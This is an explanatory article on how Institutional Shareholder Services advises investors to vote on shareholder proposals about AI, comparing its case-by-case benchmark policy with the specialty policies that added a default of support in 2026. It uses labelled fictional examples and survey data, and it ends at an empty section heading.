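# How ISS advises investors to vote on shareholder proposals about AI

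## What is ISS, and what do shareholder proposals about AI ask for?

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) is a proxy advisor, a firm that researches the items on a shareholder meeting's ballot and recommends how investors should vote. In recent years, shareholders have put proposals on the ballot asking companies to report on how they use artificial intelligence (AI), assess the harm it could do, or give a board committee responsibility for it. In its 2026 update, ISS added no rule for these proposals to its standard US voting guidelines, but it did add one to several of the alternative guidelines it offers. Investors who use different ISS guidelines can therefore receive opposite advice on the same AI proposal.

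Shareholders of US public companies vote on directors, executive pay and proposals from fellow shareholders. Most vote by proxy, which means they authorise someone else to cast their votes at the shareholder meeting. The Congressional Research Service's *Proxy Advisor Regulation* (2025) explains that institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds dominate the outcome because they are large and tend to vote. A fund with shares in thousands of companies has more ballot items than its staff could easily study, and ISS sells it help with that work.

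### The firm, its clients and its owner

ISS dates from 1985. According to ISS's *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research and Analysis*, a statement of compliance with an industry code, the firm served about 1,600 clients in 2024 and covered about 51,500 meetings in roughly 100 countries and territories. Its clients are mainly investment managers and asset owners, including the benefit plans of private and public employers. ISS does not serve retail investors directly. Its clients' holdings determine which companies it covers.

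ISS is part of ISS STOXX, a data and index business. Deutsche Börse, the Frankfurt exchange operator, already held 80% of ISS STOXX when it agreed in February 2026 to buy the rest from the investment firm General Atlantic for €1.1 billion (Deutsche Börse Group, 2026). It expected General Atlantic to exit at the end of March, and ISS STOXX now describes itself as owned by the group. Deutsche Börse said that ISS's research would continue under existing policies against interference by the owner. ISS also has written policies for the conflict of interest that arises because some of the companies whose ballots it analyses are clients of its sister business, ISS-Corporate.

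### From ballot to vote

The process starts with a feed of each client's holdings and the dates of those companies' shareholder meetings. ISS obtains the meeting documents, chiefly the proxy statement, which lists the items for a vote and gives the board's view of them. Staff then code each item by the type of issue it raises, which helps them apply the right part of a voting policy. Analysts gather publicly disclosed information and write a report with a recommendation on each item. They may talk to the company or to the shareholder behind a proposal, and the report lists those contacts. At least one other person with relevant expertise reviews the work.

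For US meetings in 2024, ISS delivered its standard report an average of 21.7 days before the meeting. The company holding the meeting gets a free copy after clients have received theirs. ISS may send clients an updated report or an alert if important information emerges before the voting deadline or if someone points out a factual error.

The client then decides how to vote and is free to go against the recommendation. Some investors have their own research teams and treat ISS's advice as one more input. Others use its reports to find the unusual items that need a closer look, and some subscribe to two proxy advisors. ISS describes its product as research and recommendations, not voting decisions.

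What ISS recommends depends on the policy the client has chosen. Its benchmark policy is the standard set of guidelines, which in 2024 consisted of 23 documents for different countries and regions, all aimed at long-term shareholder value, good governance and lower risk. A specialty policy is an alternative set for investors with particular aims. ISS offers seven:

- Sustainability, built around the concerns of investors who have signed the Principles for Responsible Investment
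- Socially Responsible Investment
- Climate
- Catholic Faith-Based
- Public Fund
- Taft-Hartley, for union pension funds
- Global Board-Aligned, which reflects the perspective of company boards

The choice of policy can change the advice a great deal. At companies in the S&P 500 index in 2024, ISS recommended votes against 3% of director candidates under the benchmark policy and 33% under the Taft-Hartley policy. On executive pay at companies in the broader Russell 3000 index, it opposed 11% of proposals under the benchmark policy and 34% under the Socially Responsible Investment policy. These figures cover only directors and pay, so they don't measure how much the policies differ on AI proposals.

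Many large investors instead write a custom policy, sometimes with ISS's help, and ISS applies it for them. ISS administers more than 400 of these policies and says that about 90% of the voted shares it processes are linked to one. Because that figure counts shares rather than clients, the largest investors weigh heavily in it. It also doesn't show how closely the custom policies resemble the benchmark. The benchmark recommendation on an AI proposal may therefore not be the one that most of those shares receive.

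### The yearly revision

ISS revises its guidelines once a year, and its process for the 2026 benchmark policy is typical. It ran a public survey from 24 July to 22 August 2025 that included a group of questions on AI governance and risk management. *2025 ISS Global Benchmark Policy Survey* (Chen and Cicalese, 2025) reports 248 responses, 165 from investors and related organisations and 83 from companies, their advisors and others. ISS also holds roundtables with clients and industry groups. Its Global Policy Board, made up of senior research staff, then drafts the changes.

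ISS then opens the drafts to public comment, and since 2008 it has posted the comments verbatim. In the 2025 round it invited views on 19 significant changes between 30 October and 12 November, and ISS Governance (2025) reported 28 responses from 12 organisations. The survey therefore draws on a much wider range of opinion than the comment period, but the public sees specific proposed changes only in the comment period. ISS announced the final benchmark changes on 25 November 2025, and they apply to meetings from 1 February 2026.

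ISS publishes its specialty policies after the November announcement, which therefore doesn't cover any changes to them. For example, ISS's *United States Climate Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* (2025) appeared on 31 December, also with a starting date of 1 February.

ISS closed its 2026 survey, which informs its 2027 policy changes, on 14 August, with roundtables and a comment period planned around it (Fenwick, *ISS Opens Its 2026 Benchmark Policy Survey*, 2026). *ISS Annual Policy Survey Signals 2027 Changes* (Goltser and Descovich, 2026) summarises the questions of interest to US companies and investors. It covers director tenure, half-yearly financial reporting, executive pay, reduced climate disclosure and nature-related risks, but not AI. The summary is selective, so the omission is only a weak sign that ISS had other priorities. The 2027 benchmark changes take effect on 1 February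 2027, and the 2026 guidelines apply to meetings before then (Duman, *ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order*, 2026).

### What a shareholder proposal can do

Rule 14a-8, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation, requires a company to include an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement unless the rule gives grounds to exclude it. Without the rule, a shareholder who wanted a vote would generally have to pay to solicit the other shareholders separately. The federal system dates from 1942, according to *Shareholder proposals rule 14a-8*, a page by the Council of Institutional Investors (CII). CII is campaigning against the SEC's 2026 proposal to repeal the rule.

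Most of these proposals are precatory, meaning they ask the board to act but do not bind it. Even if a majority of votes favours an AI report, the directors decide whether to produce one and what goes into it. The vote measures shareholder opinion and puts pressure on directors, who need the same shareholders to re-elect them.

Proponents also have only 500 words in the proxy statement to make their case, while the company may reply at any length. They must usually submit their text months before the meeting, which may matter as much as the word limit because AI changes so quickly. Chen and Cicalese note that many investors have in the past not expected every proponent to make a detailed case about the particular company, especially on familiar topics.

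That tolerance may be declining. In its 2025 survey, ISS asked when a proponent should make a detailed, company-specific case, and 43% of investors and 60% of other respondents chose "for all proposals". Another 24% of investors thought such a case was less important in some circumstances but more important when a proposal asks for action beyond disclosure. Some AI proposals ask only for disclosure, while others ask for further action.

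### The three main requests

Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* reports that by February 2024, the members of an investor coalition on ethical AI, convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance, managed more than $8.5 trillion. Many institutions also point companies to published standards, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The proposals that reach ballots are more specific, and most of those explicitly about AI make one of three requests.

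One type of proposal asks for a transparency report. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, a fund of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, asked the company to report on its use of AI in its business operations and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted for the technology. The request did not specify a harm, and Apple could have met it largely by describing what it already did.

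A request for a risk or impact assessment goes further, because it calls for a judgement. Arjuna Capital, an American investment manager, put one to Microsoft's shareholders in December 2023. It asked for a report on the risks to the company's operations and finances, and to public welfare, from misinformation and disinformation spread or generated through AI. It also asked what Microsoft planned to do about those harms and how well its efforts were working, which even a full description of the company's policies might not show.

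Other proposals concern the board itself. At Alphabet's 2024 meeting, Trillium Asset Management, another American investment manager, asked the board to amend the charter that sets out the duties of its audit and compliance committee. The change would have made the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and the company's adherence to its own published AI principles. The board could have granted the request without publishing anything new about the technology. Of these examples, it is the clearest case of a request that goes beyond disclosure, and more of the surveyed investors want a detailed case for requests of that kind.

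These requests overlap in practice. The risk assessment Arjuna requested would have been a public report, and a transparency report can describe how the board oversees AI. It is still useful to distinguish the requests because a company may already satisfy one while falling well short of another.

### ISS's own count

Mishra presents an analysis by Joseph Hong, a research associate at ISS, of the AI-related proposals on US ballots from 2022 to mid-2025. Hong uses "AI-related" more broadly than the three requests above suggest. He included proposals that were explicitly about AI, as well as proposals on any subject at companies for which AI is a substantial or core part of business strategy.

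Most of the proposals dealt with social questions: child safety, privacy and the use of data, false information, targeted advertising, the use of products for surveillance or in conflict zones, and the effects of automation on workers. Each year, some proposals also dealt with board oversight of AI and some with the environment, including the energy and water that large data centres use. Other topics included fossil fuel production and weapons development.

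Hong found that the number of AI-related proposals on US ballots did not drop in the 2025 season, even though the total number of shareholder proposals on environmental or social (E&S) matters fell significantly. Mishra attributes that fall partly to Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, SEC guidance that made it easier for companies to exclude proposals.

Under Hong's definition, a proposal can count as AI-related even if it never mentions AI. For example, a request that a large cloud-computing company set a target for its greenhouse gas emissions can count, while the same request to a steelmaker would not. The total is therefore at least as large as the number of proposals explicitly about AI, and probably much larger, since big technology companies receive many proposals on many subjects.

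The trend is harder to interpret than the level. The total could stay steady while explicit AI proposals rose and the others fell, or the reverse. The set of proposals counted can also change even if shareholders ask for the same things, because once a company makes AI central to its strategy, its other proposals are counted too. The finding supports the claim that companies built around AI kept facing shareholder proposals in a year when E&S proposals in general became scarcer, but it is much weaker evidence that demand for AI reports, risk assessments or board oversight stayed steady.

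A count of ballots also leaves out proposals that never reached a vote. CII notes that shareholders withdraw many proposals after productive talks with the company, and companies exclude others under Rule 14a-8, so the number filed and the number voted on can move in different directions. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that filings of human capital, environmental and social proposals fell by more than 30% in the 2026 season, which began after Hong's data end.

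## How does the benchmark policy judge a proposal about AI?

ISS's benchmark policy probably has no rule specifically for AI proposals. *Proxy Voting Guidelines Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026* (2025) gives new wording for four kinds of US social and environmental proposals: climate change, diversity, human rights and political contributions. None of the changes concerns AI or data privacy. The document lists only changes, so an older rule, such as one on data privacy or board committees, could still cover some AI requests.

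A general request for an AI transparency report most likely falls under the global approach, a list of factors that ISS applies worldwide to environmental and social proposals. ISS describes it as the baseline for topics without a specific benchmark policy. The specialty policies differ on this point. For example, ISS's *Sustainability Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* (2025) has a section on AI.

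The 2026 version of the global approach remains in force for meetings through January 2027.

### The test and its eight factors

The global approach is to judge each proposal case by case, with no default answer. The analyst mainly considers whether carrying out the proposal would be likely to enhance or protect shareholder value, in the short or long term. Harm to the public therefore counts only to the extent that it also affects shareholders. In Arjuna Capital's request to Microsoft, the financial risks of AI misinformation fit this test directly, while the public harm would count only if it led to something like lost customers, lawsuits or new regulation.

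ISS's *Proxy Voting Guidelines* introduces the global approach with examples of the topics it covers, from consumer and product safety to corporate political issues. AI is not among them. The analyst then considers eight factors:

- whether legislation or regulation already deals with the issue appropriately or effectively
- whether the company has already responded well enough
- whether the request is too burdensome in its scope or timing, or too prescriptive
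- how the company's relevant practices compare with any industry standard
- whether the company's practices on the issue have led to significant controversies, fines, penalties or litigation
- for disclosure requests, whether shareholders can already get enough information from the company or other public sources
- for disclosure requests, whether the company would have to reveal confidential information that could put it at a competitive disadvantage
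- whether the proposal addresses substantive matters that may affect shareholders' interests, including its effect on their rights

ISS added the last factor for 2026. Two of the eight factors concern only requests for disclosure, so they don't apply to a proposal like Trillium's at Alphabet, which sought a change to a board committee's charter. For most factors, ISS doesn't state whether they favor a vote for or against the proposal, but the wording usually makes it clear.

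### Which way each factor pushes

If a company already has good disclosure, that counts against a proposal, because the requested report would add little. This weighs more against transparency requests, like the one at Apple, than against requests for a risk assessment, which existing disclosure is less likely to satisfy. ISS also counts information from other public sources, so existing disclosure can count against a proposal even when the company itself has published nothing.

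The policy also compares the company with its industry peers. An analyst has a reason to support the proposal if the company lags its industry, and a reason to oppose it if the company matches or leads. For 2026, ISS changed "approach" to "relevant practices" in this factor, which seems to direct attention to what a company does rather than what it promises. The comparison is difficult for AI proposals because standards are still young. If no company in an industry discloses much, one that discloses very little isn't behind its peers, even though shareholders in that industry may have the most to gain from a report.

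Controversies and litigation count in favour of a proposal only if they relate to the issue it raises. A lawsuit over the data used to train a model would help a request for a report on data sourcing much more than a request about automation and jobs. The analyst must also decide whether a controversy is significant, which is hard to do early in a lawsuit.

Burden and prescriptiveness can only count against a proposal. A proposal would be vulnerable if it asked a large company to inventory all its AI tools within three months, or dictated which technical standard the company must use. Confidentiality can also only count against a proposal, and it probably matters most at companies that sell AI, because their training data and methods are valuable to competitors. A proponent can reduce both objections by letting the company choose the format and omit trade secrets.

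Under ISS's wording, regulation that deals with the issue properly counts against a proposal. A separate report may be unnecessary if lawmakers have already dealt with the issue. But strict AI laws also expose a company to more legal risk, which shareholders may want to know about. That risk can still help a proposal through the controversies factor, if the company has faced fines or lawsuits, or through the general test of shareholder value.

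A law on the same broad subject isn't enough to defeat a proposal. For example, a duty to tell job applicants that AI screens them would hardly satisfy a request for a report on AI misinformation. The factor should also carry less weight if a government repeals its rules. According to Goltser and Descovich, ISS raised a similar issue about climate in its 2026 survey, asking how shareholders should respond when regulatory changes lead companies to disclose less.

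ISS does not define "substantive" or explain how much the new factor should count. The factor seems likely to help AI proposals at companies that depend heavily on the technology and to hurt those at companies that barely use it. The reference to shareholders' rights has little bearing on a request for an AI report. It may be there because the global approach is also the baseline for proposals outside environmental and social topics.

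### A worked example

Alder and Birch are fictional insurers that use AI to process most of their claims. At each company, a shareholder requests a report, due within a year, on how the company uses AI and what ethical guidelines it follows. The company may choose the format and leave out confidential details. No law requires such a report.

Alder already publishes a yearly statement that describes its main AI systems, its guidelines and the board committee in charge. Birch's annual report has one paragraph about AI. A regulator recently fined Birch because its software wrongly rejected claims, and customers are suing. Most of the two companies' competitors publish some kind of AI policy.

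| Factor | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | No reason to oppose | No reason to oppose |
| Company's response so far | Against: guidelines and oversight in place | For: no published guidelines |
| Burden and prescriptiveness | No reason to oppose | No reason to oppose |
| Peer practice | Against: at least level with competitors | For: behind most competitors |
| Controversies and litigation | No reason to support | For: fine and lawsuit |
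| Available information | Against: main uses already public | For: little available |
| Confidentiality | No reason to oppose | No reason to oppose |
| Substantive matters | For: AI is central to claims | For: AI is central to claims |

Given these facts, an analyst would probably recommend voting against the proposal at Alder and for the same proposal at Birch. These recommendations require little judgement because most of the factors that differ between the two companies support them.

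Now suppose that customers also sue Alder. ISS publishes no weights for the factors, so an analyst has to decide whether the lawsuit outweighs Alder's good disclosure. Two analysts could both follow the policy and disagree. One might conclude that shareholders already know what they need to know. The other might notice that Alder's statement never mentioned the error rate at the centre of the lawsuit, and conclude that the disclosure wasn't sufficient. The lawsuit would then change the answer on two or three factors instead of one.

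Birch would be a hard case if there were no fine or lawsuit and its competitors disclosed as little as it does. The only argument left for the proposal would be that Birch discloses little about an important technology, and it is unclear from the policy whether that is enough for ISS to support it.

### What investors told ISS in 2025

ISS's 2025 survey gave it a chance to find out whether its clients wanted a more definite policy. The results that Chen and Cicalese published include five questions on AI governance, though not everyone answered every question.

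ISS asked whether it was appropriate to expect a company that uses AI significantly to assess its risks with a global framework, such as the OECD's AI principles or the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. Of the investors who answered, 58% thought this was probably timely for most companies, while 84% of non-investors, mainly companies and their advisors, thought it premature. An analyst applying the peer-practice factor therefore can't easily measure a company against a standard that companies mostly consider premature.

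Respondents agreed more about disclosure of how boards oversee AI. Among investors, 54% wanted it only where AI plays a significant role in the business or its strategy, and 43% wanted it in all or most cases. The figures for non-investors were 73% and 13%. In total, 96% of investors and 85% of non-investors favoured disclosure at least at companies where AI is significant. ISS arguably had enough support for a written rule on this narrower question.

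Respondents were more sceptical about what such disclosure proves. Only 19% of investors called it a strong indicator that a board understands AI, and 69% said that disclosure alone doesn't necessarily imply a solid understanding. ISS also asked about four kinds of evidence that a board is equipped to oversee AI: directors' AI expertise, training for directors, contact with outside experts, and risk management that includes AI. Chen and Cicalese report no clear preference, with each option receiving between 23% and 27% of investors' answers. But investors could choose several options, and converting shares of answers into shares of investors shows that between 73% and 88% chose each one. Investors therefore seem to want nearly all of this evidence.

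Only 21% of investor respondents and 16% of non-investors said most boards should have members with some AI expertise. Another 40% of investors would limit an AI expert or dedicated committee to companies where AI is central or poses significant risks. The other 38% said most other boards could rely on outside advisors, as did 58% of non-investors. A proposal that demands a specialist director at an ordinary company would therefore go beyond what most of these investors consider necessary.

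On the survey's question about the burden of proof, about 61% of investors and 71% of other respondents wanted proponents to make a detailed, company-specific case for every proposal. The published figures of 43% and 60% are lower because they are shares of answers, and this question also allowed several answers per respondent. About 31% of investors said such a case mattered less on familiar topics and more on novel ones. AI is still a fairly new topic for shareholder proposals, so a proponent who relies on general warnings about the technology may struggle with both groups.

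ISS did not add an AI rule to its benchmark policy after the survey. It has not linked that decision to the survey, and none of the published AI results covers how investors want ISS to treat AI proposals. Supporting these proposals by default would also have gone against the direction of the 2026 changes, which moved several other topics to case-by-case treatment. ISS attributed those moves to client feedback and, for most of the topics, to falling shareholder support. The survey fits a case-by-case approach in one respect, since many answers depended on how important AI is to the particular company.

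### Are case-by-case rules too unpredictable?

Critics argue that case-by-case rules make ISS's advice hard to predict and leave too much room for subjective judgement. *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) tested how closely ISS's recommendations follow its published guidelines. It studied 5,185 shareholder proposals at US companies from 2009 to 2021 and matched 4,566 of them to an ISS guideline. About 45% of the guidelines in use in 2021 were case-by-case, up from 15% in 2010. Case-by-case rules covered 27% of proposals in 2021, a smaller share because some guidelines cover many more proposals than others.

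The researchers then gave Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, the text of each proposal, the arguments on both sides and the ISS guideline, and asked it to recommend a vote for or against. Its recommendations matched those of ISS on 75% of proposals overall. In 2021, they matched on 80% of proposals under "generally vote for" rules but only 62% under case-by-case rules.

That gap supports the objection, but the model is a poor measure of how predictable the advice is. ISS supported 69% of the case-by-case proposals in 2021, so always guessing "for", without reading any documents, would have been more accurate than the model. The same guess would have been right on 89% of the "generally vote for" proposals. Case-by-case advice was therefore harder to predict on this measure too, though it was far from random.

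The model also worked from the proxy statement and whatever it had learned in training. ISS's analysts can look up a company's lawsuits and compare its practices with those of its peers, as many case-by-case rules require, so some of the mismatches may come from those facts rather than arbitrary judgement. ISS also didn't always support proposals for which Lee and Souther found a rule to vote for without exceptions. It supported only 59% of them in 2011 and all of them in 2021, when there were just four.

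More worryingly, ISS was more likely to oppose a proposal that the model supported when the company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant (19.9% of cases, compared with 12.3% elsewhere). Lee and Souther do not claim that the consultants caused the difference, since companies that hire them may also fight proposals in other ways. Still, if companies can influence ISS's judgement, a rule with no default gives them more opportunity to do so.

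The argument for judging each company separately is that AI matters to different companies in very different ways. If ISS supported proposals by default, it would favour the same report at Alder, where the report adds little, and at Birch, where shareholders need it. Written exceptions could cover some of these differences, but ISS would have to anticipate them. Lee and Souther acknowledge that case-by-case rules let a proxy advisor avoid one-size-fits-all advice.

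However, the study gives some reason to doubt that ISS's flexibility leads to good judgements. Among environmental and social proposals that failed, the model's support predicted more severe environmental and social incidents at the company in the following year, while ISS's support did not significantly predict them. This is only a partial test of ISS's judgement, because ISS judges proposals by their effect on shareholder value and doesn't set out to forecast incidents.

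Lee and Souther could not match 619 proposals to any guideline, and these may be the most relevant comparison for AI proposals. ISS supported 172 of them, or about 28%, compared with 74% of proposals under case-by-case rules. The lack of a specific rule could therefore be a worse sign for a proponent than a case-by-case rule. But the unmatched proposals covered many subjects, and the data end before the AI requests at Microsoft, Apple and Alphabet, so 28% is not a forecast for AI proposals.

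## How does this compare with ISS's rules on other topics and with its specialty policies?

Until February 2026, ISS generally supported requests for reports on several topics under its benchmark policy, including climate risk and human rights, unless it had a reason to oppose them. Requests for reports on AI appear to have had no such default. ISS has now removed the default for the other topics, which narrows the gap without making the benchmark policy more favorable to AI proposals. Meanwhile, ISS wrote a default of support for AI proposals into at least three of its specialty policies.

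### Four topics that lost a default of support

ISS changed its US benchmark rules for disclosure requests on four topics:

- climate change, covering both climate-related risks and greenhouse gas emissions
- workforce diversity, including the data that US employers report to the government on a form called EEO-1
- human rights and labour standards at the company or its suppliers
- political contributions and spending through trade associations

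For meetings before 1 February 2026, each of these rules began with "generally vote for", but all are now case-by-case. Analysts still look at much the same facts, especially how much the company already discloses and whether it has faced recent controversies. The change matters most when those facts are limited or conflicting, because the rules no longer have a default, which used to decide such cases in the proponent's favour.

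Some of the old defaults were narrower on paper than their label suggests. ISS generally supported requests for diversity data unless the company already disclosed enough or had no recent significant violations or litigation over equal employment. Read literally, the rule made an exception for a company with poor disclosure but a clean legal record. ISS probably didn't apply its exceptions that strictly, given the high rate of support that Lee and Souther found under "generally vote for" rules. In 2021 that rate was 20 percentage points higher than under case-by-case rules, but the two groups covered different topics, so the gap is only a rough guide to a default's effect.

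The human rights rule changed more in substance. Previously, ISS supported requests for a report, and the only stated exception was for companies that had already published the information. Analysts now also consider whether the company lags its peers and whether it has had recent, significant controversies, fines or litigation. A company that publishes nothing can now argue against a report on the grounds that its peers publish nothing either.

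ISS gave different reasons for different topics:

| Topic | Client feedback | Falling shareholder support | Changing regulation | Better company disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and emissions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workforce diversity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Political contributions | Yes | – | – | – |

For political contributions, ISS said only that clients' feedback had led it to an approach closer to broad shareholder sentiment.

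Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025), a law firm's briefing, suggests that the changes may reflect political pressure on proxy advisors as well as investor sentiment. Cooley thinks they probably respond to complaints that the advisors favoured environmental and social proposals regardless of a company's circumstances. Another law firm's briefing, Paul, Weiss' *ISS Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates*, describes a retreat from "blanket support" amid regulatory pressure. "Blanket" is too strong, since the old rules had exceptions, but both firms are right that the changes came while proxy advisors were under pressure.

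The evidence for this reading is circumstantial. ISS removed its default support for proposals but kept, in the same sections, three rules that favour companies. It still generally opposes requests for information on suppliers' diversity efforts, and it opposes proposals to ban political contributions or to publish them in newspapers. That pattern would suit ISS's political critics. But ISS also considers these requests costly or harmful to the company, which could explain why it kept the rules.

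The timing doesn't settle the matter either. The Trump administration issued its executive order on proxy advisors, which Walsh describes in *New Proxy Advisor Developments* (2026), on 8 December 2025, about two weeks after ISS announced the changes. The order therefore can't have prompted them, though earlier pressure could have. Three weeks after the order, ISS published new rules in two specialty policies to support AI proposals by default, which seems unlikely if it only wanted to placate its critics. But the benchmark policy is ISS's standard product and attracts more attention. Client feedback and political pressure are also hard to separate, because many of ISS's clients were under similar pressure.

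ISS was more selective about opposing management on environmental and social proposals in the 2026 season, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive*. The loss of the defaults would help explain this, although the mix of proposals also changes from year to year.

The main remaining disadvantage for AI proposals under the benchmark is that they have no tailored list of factors. Analysts have three listed factors to consider when a proposal requests a report on human rights standards, but a request for an AI report probably falls under the broader factors of the global approach.

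### The human rights rule, and why framing matters

ISS's human rights rule has three branches. All are now case-by-case, but only the branch on reports changed in 2026.

| Request | What the analyst considers |
|---|---|
| Report on labour or human rights standards and policies | Whether the information is already public; whether the company lags its peers; recent significant controversies, fines or litigation |
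| Adopt or implement such standards | Scope of the request; disclosure of existing policies and practices; consistency with international standards; peer practice; monitoring of the company's and suppliers' facilities; membership of fair labour or human rights initiatives; business in high-risk markets; recent significant controversies, fines or litigation |
| Assess human rights risks, or report on the process for assessing them | Disclosure of policies and practices, including how the company implements and oversees them; whether its industry or locations have a history of human rights concerns; recent significant controversies and any remedial steps; whether the request is too burdensome or prescriptive |

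Shareholders can raise many concerns about AI through more than one kind of proposal. For example, a proposal on the website of the PRI, the body behind the Principles for Responsible Investment, requests an AI transparency report and cites possible discrimination in personnel decisions and mass layoffs. A shareholder with the same concerns could ask for a human rights assessment instead. In 2026, faith-based investors sought one covering the products and services of Palantir, a data analytics company, according to a voting guide from NWCRI, a coalition of such investors.

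Suppose Cedar, a fictional company, sells face-recognition software to police forces, some of them in countries with a history of abuses. It has published ethical principles and a description of its main products, but nothing on who enforces the principles. Its competitors disclose about as much. Cedar has faced no fines or lawsuits.

If a shareholder asked for a report on Cedar's use of AI and its ethical guidelines, the analyst would probably apply the global approach. Cedar could answer that its principles and main uses are already public, that it matches its peers and that further detail would help competitors. AI's importance to Cedar's business favours the proposal, but the analyst seems more likely to recommend voting against it.

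Now suppose the shareholder asks Cedar to assess the human rights risks of the same software. Cedar's published principles help it less here, because the analyst also looks for information on implementation and oversight. Cedar's line of business and locations count in the proposal's favour. Matching its competitors wouldn't help Cedar, because peer practice isn't one of ISS's factors for human rights risk assessments. If the request leaves Cedar enough freedom over method and timing, ISS could well support it.

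However, the branch covers human rights risks in a company's "operations or in its supply chain", and the police's use of Cedar's software is arguably part of neither. An analyst who took that view would presumably fall back on the global approach, and the framing would lose much of its benefit. The assessment is also a bigger request than the report, because Cedar would have to judge the effects of its products as well as describe them.

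Before February 2026, the shareholder had a third and probably better option: asking for a report on Cedar's human rights policies for its AI products. ISS would generally have supported that request unless the information was already public. Its support would now be less certain, since Cedar is level with its peers and has no controversies. The 2026 change therefore did hurt proponents of AI proposals after all, because they could previously get ISS's default support by framing a request about AI as one about human rights.

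### The AI rule in the specialty policies

ISS took the opposite course in its Sustainability policy for the US. ISS added a section on AI where the previous edition had none. It lists areas in which AI could pose material risks to a company's operations:

- energy use that affects a company's emissions targets and climate plans
- the use of AI to expand fossil fuel production
- data centres' use of water, especially in places prone to drought
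- child safety
- customers' use of AI for surveillance and censorship
- the acquisition and use of data, including privacy, safety and intellectual property
- effects on workers, such as bias, monitoring and automation
- a "just AI transition", which concerns fair treatment of the people whose work AI changes
- misinformation and disinformation
- targeted advertising that invades privacy or promotes hatred or discrimination
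- the human rights effects of weapons

The recommendation is to generally vote for proposals that ask companies to prepare reports or adopt policies "in line with internationally accepted frameworks". It covers AI's whole life cycle and value chain, from components and data to the uses of finished products. ISS's *2026 Taft-Hartley Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* and *Climate Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* (2025) contain nearly identical wording. The Climate version covers child safety and misinformation, so investors who chose that policy because of emissions also get a default position on AI issues that have little to do with emissions.

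In all three documents, ISS says that the rule "codifies existing policy application", makes its assessments more transparent and responds to clients who called AI a priority at recent roundtables. If so, analysts were already supporting many of these proposals under the three policies, and support is unlikely to jump in 2026. The statement also suggests that ISS can have a settled approach to AI well before it publishes one. Its benchmark analysts may likewise share an unpublished approach to AI proposals.

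### What the AI rule leaves unclear

ISS doesn't name the frameworks it means. Mishra calls the OECD's AI principles and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics internationally accepted, and also mentions NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The OECD and UNESCO texts are therefore very likely among the frameworks ISS means. NIST's is less certain, because it comes from a US government agency.

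It is also unclear how closely a proposal must follow a framework. The transparency request at Apple didn't require the company to follow an outside standard. A strict reading of the rule would exclude such a request, but a looser one would include it because transparency is one of the OECD's principles. The looser reading would also include almost any other reasonable request for an AI report. It seems more likely, since ISS introduces the rule by describing requests for more disclosure in general, but a careful proponent would still name a framework.

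Requests about the board are harder to classify. ISS says in that introduction that shareholders have sought disclosure on board oversight, so a request for a report on how directors oversee AI probably qualifies. A new board committee is neither a report nor, in the ordinary sense, a policy. Trillium's proposal at Alphabet falls between these two cases because it concerns a committee charter, which is arguably a kind of policy. The list of risks doesn't help because it leaves out board oversight, though it otherwise closely follows the list of proposal topics in Mishra's article, which appeared nine days earlier.

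ISS could have removed this doubt with a few words. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey by the shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, quotes the voting policy of Railpen, a British pension fund. Railpen lists board oversight among the subjects of AI resolutions it may support, and it separately asks boards to consider committees for topics such as AI. Its policy is clearer than ISS's about what it covers but makes a weaker commitment, since Railpen promises only to consider voting in favour.

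ISS also doesn't explain when the word "generally" in its new AI rule allows exceptions. Sullivan & Cromwell's *ISS Publishes New Climate Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2020) explains that when ISS uses "generally vote for", the voter should first consider certain mitigating factors, which the guidelines list for each kind of proposal. ISS lists none in the AI rule, so it is unclear whether it would still recommend voting for another report at a company like Alder, the fictional insurer that already publishes a good AI statement. The old benchmark rules on emissions and diversity were clearer because they specified what would count as enough.

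### Which policies have the rule?

The other specialty policies vary widely. Socially Responsible Investment (SRI) clients may get similar advice without an AI rule. ISS's *SRI Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* (2025), which covers markets outside the US, has no AI section, but its general rule favours social and environmental proposals that promote good corporate citizenship and long-term value for shareholders and other stakeholders. Harm to the public can therefore count for more than it does under the benchmark policy. The rule also favours requests for more disclosure, particularly where a company hasn't dealt adequately with shareholders' concerns.

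ISS's *Catholic Faith Based International Policy Updates* has the same general default but omits the extra sentence on disclosure. Neither document establishes ISS's position on US companies, for which it writes separate guidelines. In both, ISS calls its framework case-by-case, but the rule begins by favouring proposals, so it is unclear how strong the default is.

ISS's *Public Fund Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* (2025) dates from January 2025, almost a year before the AI rule appeared in the other policies, so it doesn't show how the public fund policy treats AI proposals in the 2026 season.

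By contrast, the US version of the Global Board-Aligned policy replaces the benchmark's separate environmental and social rules with a general practice of following the board, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. ISS makes an exception where more disclosure would directly enhance or protect shareholder value and reflect a "clearly established reporting standard in the market". AI reporting probably has no such standard yet, since many companies told ISS in 2025 that even the OECD and NIST frameworks were premature.

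| Policy | Written AI rule for 2026? | Starting point for an AI report request |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Probably not | Case-by-case |
| Sustainability | Yes | Generally vote for |
| Taft-Hartley | Yes | Generally vote for |
| Climate | Yes | Generally vote for |
| SRI | Not in the international updates; unclear for the US | Leans for, outside the US |
| Catholic Faith-Based | Not in the international updates; unclear for the US | Leans for, outside the US |
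| Public Fund | Unclear | Unclear |
| Global Board-Aligned | Probably not | Follow the board, with a narrow exception |

### Opposite advice on one ballot item

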